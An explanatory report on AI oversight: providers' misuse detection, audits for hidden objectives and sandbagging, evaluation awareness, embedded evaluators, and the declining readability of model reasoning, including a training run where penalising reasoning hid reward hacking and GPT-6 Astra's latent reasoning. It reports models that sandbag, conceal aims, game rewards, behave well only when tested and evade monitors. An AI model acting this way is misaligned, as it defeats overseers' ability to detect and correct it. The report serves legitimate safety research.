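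Outsiders can sometimes catch a broken promise without any access. The security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing bait and watched for anyone using it. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, reports that this exposed three breached providers, and that thieves tried stolen keys to Amazon's cloud within hours. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for keeping secrets out of such prompts, so he has an interest in his conclusion that zero retention is a promise and not a control. The test also can't show that a provider kept its promise, because a provider could secretly store every prompt on a server guarded well enough that nobody steals the bait.

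Stored logs can be subject to court orders as well as theft. In the New York Times' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. The new systems keep a log in those customers' own accounts. According to the DeepLearning.AI comparison, neither company has addressed whether someone suing the provider could obtain that log.

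### Whether a category label is enough to act on

Serious misuse is rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts. In an invented example, a provider has a million business accounts, 100 of which belong to customers planning attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand. It therefore flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent accounts, so only about one alert in twelve is correct. The same problem arises whenever innocent accounts greatly outnumber attackers' accounts.

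A reviewer who can read the conversations can quickly clear many of the innocent accounts, but one who sees only "cyber, high severity" cannot. Closing every flagged account would punish about eleven innocent customers for each attacker, and ignoring the alerts would make the system pointless. A severity score helps by letting the provider act on only the worst cases, but the provider then misses attackers with lower scores.

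A label is good enough for steps that a provider can easily reverse, such as asking the customer for an explanation or blocking one kind of request for a few days. Closing a hospital's account or reporting someone to the police requires evidence, and under Private Safety Processing the customer holds that evidence. An innocent customer has a reason to share it, but then gives up its privacy when it is accused. A law firm may be unable to share the text without breaching a client's confidence.

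Gogia said the two companies originally disagreed over custody, with Anthropic wanting enough content to investigate the case and OpenAI wanting the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI by also sending the alert to the customer. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) confirms that customers in the beta investigate alerts internally.

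### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending alerts to the customer works well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, because the customer is a victim in both cases, but it works badly when the customer's own management is behind the misuse. If the insurer in the example were a front for a criminal group, alerts from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would show the group which of its activities had been flagged.

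OpenAI's design works better here because OpenAI also receives the label and can cut the customer off. But it would be acting on little evidence, and the customer would control the rest. The customer could refuse to share its logs, or share an edited selection. A provider could detect editing by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each request, but it still couldn't recover a log that the customer had deleted.

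OpenAI can also apply two stricter settings. Under the first, called Private Retention, it can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer and store that customer's text, encrypted, on its own systems. Human reviewers can't read the text unless the law requires it. Under the second, called Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep text that its software has flagged and have employees read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Safety Retention is close to Anthropic's June rule, except that OpenAI applies it to individual customers it suspects of misuse.

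But OpenAI has promised to give affected customers written notice before either setting takes effect. Honest customers need that notice to protect their own clients, but it also lets a dishonest customer stop before OpenAI has kept anything. Anthropic likewise reserves the right to withdraw its temporary zero-retention offer in response to misuse, but doing so would not recover conversations that nobody stored.

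Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on which customers the providers approve. Both restrict these arrangements to eligible businesses. A large, regulated bank is less likely to be a criminal front than a newly registered company, but screening does little to stop an established organisation from misusing a model, particularly a government agency.

### Activity spread over several providers

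Neither company's system covers what a customer does elsewhere. If the user at the insurer had put Monday's question to Claude and Thursday's to ChatGPT, Anthropic and OpenAI would each have had only one unremarkable conversation to check. The user could have put the last question to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no provider would have seen it.

Longer retention wouldn't fix this, because a complete record of one provider's traffic still contains only part of the activity. The providers could exchange warnings about suspicious accounts, but to establish that two accounts belonged to the same person, they would first have to share identifying details about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A false alarm at one company could then shut an innocent customer out of several. Category labels would also be hard to combine unless the companies defined their categories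 the same way.

An honest customer is in a better position. Both new systems let customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, so an insurer that uses Claude and ChatGPT could search the two logs together. It could also add its records of staff logins and network traffic, which neither provider has. A company that takes this seriously could watch its own employees and agents more thoroughly than any AI provider can. No such combined record exists for someone who opens separate accounts under different names.

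### Models on classified government networks

On a classified government network, the provider may not be able to see anything. Anthropic described this situation in court in March 2026. It had refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and government lawyers argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

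Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in a sworn declaration that the company had no such power. He said it had no back door or remote kill switch, its employees could not log in to the department's systems, and it could not see what military users typed. It could supply an updated model only if the government and the cloud company running the system approved.

The declaration was a good defence against the charge of sabotage. It also means that Anthropic could not have detected a breach of the two restrictions it was fighting to keep. Once the model was installed, those restrictions depended on Claude's training, which might lead it to refuse some requests, and on the department's willingness to honour its contract.

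In February 2026, OpenAI announced a different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which uses the department's new name. Its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI employees with security clearances would stay involved. OpenAI said this would let it verify that the department respected its limits, including by running and updating classifiers, programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden.

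If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see and stop more than Anthropic could. But a request to find links among a set of phone records looks much the same whether the records belong to one foreign suspect or come from a programme that covers millions of Americans. The information needed to tell the two apart may be in another government database that OpenAI's software never reads. If a cleared employee did notice a violation, secrecy law would limit what they could tell the public. The department's inspector general and the congressional committees that oversee the department can ask for the records, if the department has kept them.

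## How much access an auditor needs

Anthropic and OpenAI monitor how their models are used to catch customers who misuse them. An auditor has to consider whether the model itself is at fault, often before any customer has used it. The provider can let the auditor send prompts, look inside the model, read its training data or retrain a copy. Each of these exposes more of what the provider wants to keep private, so it matters how much the auditor gains from each.

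### Finding a hidden objective

In the best-known experiment on this question, Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose, then asked four teams to investigate it (Marks, Treutlein et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The teams did not know what the objective was or how the model had acquired it.

Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models have flaws, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them for higher scores. Marks and colleagues trained a chatbot on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and tested it on the rest. The chatbot exploited those too, although it had only read about them, so it seemed to have learned a general aim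 of pleasing reward models. Finally, they trained it to conceal that aim when questioned.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams each had three days to find a model's objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

The successful teams searched the training data, which contained the invented documents. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features people can often recognise, such as a topic or a tone. They also wrote prompts designed to get past the model's training to conceal information.

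The result supports giving auditors more than chat access, but only one team worked without the extra access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The other three had both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show how much each helped. A real model's training data is also unlikely to include documents that spell out its hidden objective.

### Models that underperform on purpose

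Companies decide how many safeguards a model needs partly by testing it for dangerous abilities. If a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on those tests, the company may release it with too few safeguards.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute to test whether auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models. It trained two to imitate a weaker model under certain conditions, and gave two of the three harmless ones odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors.

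The three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They had the weights and could read the activations, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, when guessing would have got two or three right. They suspected all three harmless models and called Cedar, a sandbagger, "the only model that should be deployed".

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, and the auditors became 96% confident that Cedar was sandbagging. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the final score was only two out of five. The auditors had correctly suspected the other sandbagger in the first round, but now changed their minds. Training it on the hacking tasks where it underperformed would probably have exposed it, but they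 ran out of time.

Letting auditors train a model therefore seems more useful here than letting them look inside it. A company could also train its model on a few correct answers before every test, which might remove any sandbagging without revealing whether there had been any. Taylor and colleagues built their model to underperform on cue, so this training may work less well on a model that has learned to sandbag to serve its own goals.

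### An AI agent as the auditor

Human auditors are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know what the model was hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and had an AI agent audit them. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, and could submit ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

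With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the models' internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or changed a model's internals performed worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, they lowered it by about four percentage points. One target argued against AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 attempts by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with the best black-box tool.

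These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's experiment, because the successful human teams had the training data and none of the tools gave it to the agent. The best tool also requires control over how text enters the model, which an auditor would have to ask the provider for because an ordinary chat window doesn't offer it. The agent often received useful evidence from the internals but failed to draw the right conclusion, so a more capable agent might get more out of the same tools.

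Black-box audits seem to work best on models that openly mention their biases. *How to train your model organism (2026)* reports a correlation of 0.79 between the success of a black-box audit and how often the model mentioned its planted bias. A bias that a model never mentioned would be much harder to detect from outside.

### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 test prompts and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants to know how high p could be before a clean record became implausible, and the usual threshold for that is 5%:

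(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 clean tests, the rule lets the auditor say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is at most 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million clean tests. A short record of clean tests proves very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action (2026)* applies the same formula to AI agents and calculates that ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

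The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 20 questions and reworded each of them 50 times, the results may provide little more evidence than 20 tests, which would raise the limit to about 14%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every failure and that the tests resemble real use. Ordinary users might encounter a failure three times in 1,000, but an attacker who searches for failures will find them more often.

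Human supervision can also distort the record. If a reviewer blocks an agent's bad actions and the company counts only the approved ones, a clean record partly reflects the reviewer's work. The company can't use that record to put an upper bound on how often the agent would fail without a reviewer, which it needs to know before removing the reviewer.

### When a model recognises the test

The rule of three also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A hypothetical model that misbehaves in 1% of real uses, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, would fail only 0.1% of tests. It would have about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 in a row. If it passed, the auditor would report a limit of 3,000 failures per million uses, when the true figure was 10,000. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean results would show how it behaves in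 real use.

Models recognise some tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and the later Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who only searched the reasoning text for such mentions would have concluded that the later model recognised tests less often.

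Access to a model's internals might reveal that it has recognized a test even when it doesn't write this down. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning text. They then tried three families of methods that read activations, without supplying the symbol's meaning. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

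The symbol is an imperfect label, though. It appeared in nearly all answers to one set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 5% of answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The model had mostly learned to flag questions that look like an exam, which is different from suspecting a safety test. This should make recognition easier to detect, so the methods' failure is discouraging.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* describes mixed evidence. One group found little effect on the answers of open-weight models, while others found that models refused more requests or took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested. Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress thoughts about being tested. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models (2026)*, this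 made the model more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

The uncertainty has already stopped at least one audit from reaching a conclusion, and that result was more useful than a clean record would have been. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

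A company that can't rule out bad behaviour by testing can still put a filter in front of the model. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a cryptographic assumption, for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They acknowledge that the models in the proof are contrived. The theorem doesn't establish how often the problem arises in models that companies build, whether filters could still stop most misuse, or whether a filter that reads the model's internals would do better.

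### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, because a clean result means little unless readers know how the auditor obtained it. An audit report would state its level so that readers would know how much to rely on it.

| Level | Access | Duration | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Prompts and outputs for several versions, reasoning text, some internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
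| 2, moderate | A partial view of internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any process | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

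Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for companies with highly capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged level 1 achievable immediately and level 2 by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if substantial investment began soon. They describe level 4 as strong enough to verify a treaty between rival states.

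The higher levels cover the whole company because even a perfect audit of one model can miss risks elsewhere in the company. For example, a company might submit its well-guarded public chatbot while its own staff use a version with fewer restrictions and access to more tools.

However, the levels grade what an auditor may examine, not what the auditor will find, so a level is best read as a limit on what an audit could detect. The auditors in the sandbagging contest had the weights, which is more than level 1 requires, and still did worse than guessing.

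### Reviewing an argument without the model

Outsiders can also examine a company's reasoning without access to its model. Google DeepMind, for example, published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation well enough. Tests indicated that Gemini did not meet these conditions.

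*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people working about a day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published material.

The reviewers found a weak premise in the safety case, which assumed that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm and concluded that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. They pointed to two accidents. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both accidents happened without stealth,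 because people had access to an important system and its ordinary checks failed.

The reviewers also judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was sandbagging. More generally, the reviewers argued that black-box tests alone cannot justify a decision where a mistake could be so serious.

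The published material left other questions unanswered. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They held the argument to the standard of a deployment decision, which may be harsh if DeepMind wrote it as research. The right employee could have answered both questions in an afternoon. Giving reviewers access to staff reveals far less of a company's confidential information than giving them access to weights, and it would have been more useful for this kind of review.

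### Why companies limit access

Until recently, most outside evaluators had only black-box access and little time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, as Charnock and colleagues note in their study of evaluators' access.

Companies fear theft, leaks and lost staff time. An outsider can work out facts about a model's size and design without seeing its weights, just from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Longer evaluations can delay a release. A company may also worry that evaluators will find something embarrassing, or something a court could later order them to disclose.

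Technical controls can address some of these concerns. A company can give evaluators temporary accounts on an interface that runs approved analyses of a model's internals without exposing the weights, and it can log everything they do. Trusted execution environments, the protected hardware that WhatsApp uses, could hide the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the company. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

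The simpler answer is to have evaluators work on site. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that regulators already send inspectors into nuclear plants, banks and meat processors. On-site evaluators can use company computers, so sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building, and they can ask an engineer what a confusing log entry means. But they may overhear secrets unrelated to their work. A company can reduce that risk by vetting the evaluators, separating their workspace from other projects, and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor.

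On-site work also lets evaluators see a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught several recent incidents, because the incidents arose much earlier in development. Apollo now does this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but testing a finished model can't prevent an incident that happened during its development.

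### Evaluators on site

In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR has since worked on site at OpenAI too, and the chief executives of both companies have promised outside evaluators access similar to that of the companies' own employees.

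Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October with a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators will examine the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

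OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo, will have six people at the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors during training, in tests and in internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes "scoped rules of access", which sounds narrower than an employee's access.

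A company could undo much of the benefit by redacting bad news. Charnock and colleagues recommend limiting redactions to sensitive information and having the evaluator state whether any of them affect the report's conclusions. They also want companies to give evaluators a reason for refusing any request for access. Apollo obtained a related protection from OpenAI, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refused to let Apollo see a training run, for example, Apollo could tell readers that its assessment didn't cover that run.

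These protections depend on agreements with the companies, unlike a regulator's legal right of access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. Brundage and colleagues recommend finding ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit. That would reduce the financial pressure, but a company that chooses its evaluators could still replace a critical one.

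## Google's training error and the future of readable reasoning

Evaluators inside an AI company can read the text a model writes while it works through a problem. That text is much less useful if training has taught the model to leave things out. Google accidentally trained a model this way and describes the result in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong.

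### A penalty that reached the reasoning text

The accident happened during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Models often learn shortcuts this way, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may write one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The program scores well but is useless for anything else.

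Google penalised shortcuts, but in this run the grader also had access to the model's reasoning text, so the penalty applied to that text too. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and a grader that relies on the text cannot distinguish the two.

During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning text, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

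If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the problem grew by about a quarter, with 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Anyone who tracked only the words would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The model apparently still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words.

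In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning text, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. If a model trained like this writes that it is about to fake a test result, an overseer should still believe it. But the lack of an admission is little evidence of good behaviour unless the overseer knows that nobody penalised admissions.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model, so the percentages don't measure how often Gemini 4 conceals a shortcut. They also exclude any shortcuts that Google's analysis missed in the solutions. The damage may vary a lot, too. OpenAI made the same mistake while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no clear loss of readability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

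### When a model needs to write

An ordinary language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, each of which does part of the calculation. It can look back at the numbers it computed for earlier words, but those numbers feed only into higher layers. When a problem needs a longer chain of dependent steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as a person does when multiplying two long numbers on paper. People can then read what the model wrote.

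On an easier problem, the written reasoning may play no part in producing the answer. A model that screens job applications can probably judge a CV without writing anything. It may reject an applicant largely because of their surname and then give respectable reasons that didn't affect the decision, since it doesn't need to write down the real reason to act on it.

METR (2025) describes a test of this difference by researchers at Google DeepMind. They gave a model a hard question in one science and told it to make its reasoning look like work on another. A second model then judged whether the text contained reasoning about the real subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both struggled to hide that subject, because they needed the text to solve the problem. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, and that reading a model's reasoning catches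 more misbehaviour than watching its actions alone.

But a model can need to reason in text to do a job without needing to write anything incriminating. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, compares this to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook but can still use it for train times. The risk is greatest when the model's actions also look ordinary. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

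### What 25 experts expect

For *Loss of Oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues drew on published research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. Models may put less of their reasoning into words, or get better at recognising tests. Systems that now store memories as text may start storing them as lists of numbers. Some may keep changing their own weights between sessions, so that the model in use is no longer exactly the one an auditor approved.

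The report rates these problems for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55 to 75% chance that a problem will reach the stated severity before AI systems can do all AI research themselves. Severity runs from low to extremely high. An extremely high rating means that the problem would substantially compromise one source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. A problem could therefore be rated very severe for reasoning text without affecting the monitoring of actions. The ratings don't cover systems far more capable than humans.

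Taylor and colleagues call reasoning text the most informative signal monitors now have, and say it is under significant pressure. Watching only a model's actions gives a minimum of oversight, which works best when the harmful act is obvious, such as deleting a customer database. Writing in a personal capacity, Taylor nevertheless calls current oversight "pretty decent", because overseers can usually catch models that misbehave deliberately.

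UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises several points on which the experts disagreed. One is whether latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal numbers, will replace written reasoning. They also disagreed about whether monitoring and blocking actions would prevent enough harm, whether a model's response to a staged temptation is a good guide to how it behaves in real use, and whether models trained to be honest about themselves would stay honest after release.

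Whether models move to latent reasoning affects the answers to all the other questions. If models keep writing out their reasoning, overseers can sometimes read it to tell whether a model recognized a staged temptation as a test. If models stop, overseers will have to rely much more on blocking harmful actions and on the models' own honesty.

Interviews can uncover problems that nobody has published on, especially when some of the experts work with unreleased models, but they can't establish how common a problem is. Twenty-five people who have read the same papers may share the same mistakes, and company employees have interests of their own. Ratings such as "likely" are the research team's judgements, not measured frequencies or the results of a vote.

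### Reasoning and communicating in numbers

In one form of latent reasoning, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, the model feeds the numerical output of a group of layers back into the start of that group, perhaps many times, before it produces a word. Running fifty layers four times allows a chain of up to 200 steps without any writing.

新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese article on the technique, describes two published results. Google researchers found in 2025 that a model that ran its k layers L times came close to an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. In another experiment, a model with 3.5 billion weights performed about as well as one with 50 billion when it looped enough times.

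Each loop takes computing time, so the savings come from using a smaller model and writing fewer words. According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, the savings can be considerable, and many business customers are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models.

Words also carry little information compared with the numbers inside the model. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, since log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6. A layer of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 128,000 bits. Much of that may be redundant, but a model that has to express an intermediate result in words probably loses some of the information.

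Two agents could exchange these numbers directly. One would send its activations and the other would feed them into its own layers, saving the time they would spend writing and reading. This is simplest between copies of one model, because the same numbers mean the same thing in both. Alex Mallen, a researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, thinks that large groups of agents might start to communicate this way, and that companies would then lose a lot by going back to words.

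Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent and the supplier's agent had negotiated over the steel brackets like this. The manufacturer's log would show when each message was sent and how large it was, and the quote of €2.39 would still arrive. But the manufacturer couldn't read the messages to find out whether its agent had revealed the €2.40 limit. Companies that bargain with each other therefore have a reason to insist that their agents communicate in words. A company running a thousand copies of its own model has less reason to insist on this, and may be the only party able to object.

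### What OpenAI changed in Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. A year earlier, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which urged developers to consider how their design decisions affect the readability of reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if The Information's story was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines.

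Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the longest chain of calculation in the company's current leading models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write out long reasoning. Several of the critics said they were relieved, but they worried that OpenAI or a competitor would now gradually increase the looping. Kahn reports that several experts feared the precedent more than Astra itself.

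Outsiders had to take Pachocki's figure on trust. The policy analyst Dean Ball compared the dispute to arguing on social media about a public company's finances instead of reading its audited accounts. The evaluators now working inside these companies could reasonably check the depth of a model's calculations.

### How readable the newest models are

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well someone can tell, from the available evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes nearly 30 pages to the subject, and many of the results, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, are discouraging.

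OpenAI tests how often a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning text should look like or leave out. A model that is good at this might also be able to hide something. For texts of roughly a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models did much worse, with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeding 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published an article called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

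Astra also tended to write less when it was doing something improper and knew a monitor was reading. OpenAI says monitors that read both Astra's text and actions still work reliably. In one test, they always detected when Astra was secretly working on a maths problem that needed written steps, so the model apparently can't hide long reasoning inside innocent text. But a wrong answer gives a monitor of actions very little evidence, and OpenAI thinks it would probably fail to catch Astra underperforming on purpose.

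Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing anything. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without written working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The institute had warned in September that such an estimate might be too high if the problems were in Astra's training data. Even a much smaller increase would mean that models could do more tasks without revealing their reasoning.

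These measurements are a partial check on the experts' forecasts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says it did not intend this. Its researchers blamed the drop in monitorability on the model's greater intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that this is the whole explanation, because the decline was larger than the earlier trend suggested. The cause matters because developers can change a training method that makes models less readable, but they are unlikely to give up intelligence.

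Later evidence suggests several causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without text when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and after some design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI's researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

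According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, had more control over its reasoning text than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for such control did not exist yet.

### Keeping reasoning readable

Developers can start by keeping graders away from the reasoning text. In OpenAI's March 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, researchers included a monitor of that text in the training reward. Light training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, which might tempt developers to grade the reasoning, but heavier training risked teaching the agents to hide their intentions.

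Leaving the reasoning text alone during training isn't always enough to keep it honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments that trained open models with a common penalty for departing from their earlier version. The models learned to take shortcuts while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly, even though the penalty was not aimed at shortcuts. Perhaps honest-looking text was closer to what the earlier version would have written.

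Agents also make the rule harder to follow. Pachocki points out that models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in an issue brief that grading a model's reasoning steps might be worthwhile for safety even if it makes the text less reliable as evidence. The Forum suggests that developers might give up a small gain in capability to keep reasoning legible, but treats this as one consideration among many.

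Developers can also track readability from one model to the next. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its main measure (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). The measure multiplies the share of bad behaviour a monitor catches by the share of innocent behaviour it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, while one that flags everything scores zero.

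A score like this can show a company that readability has fallen, but it doesn't commit the company to do anything. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it does not give the limit. Pachocki (2026) admits in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on reasoning text is "progressively diminishing".

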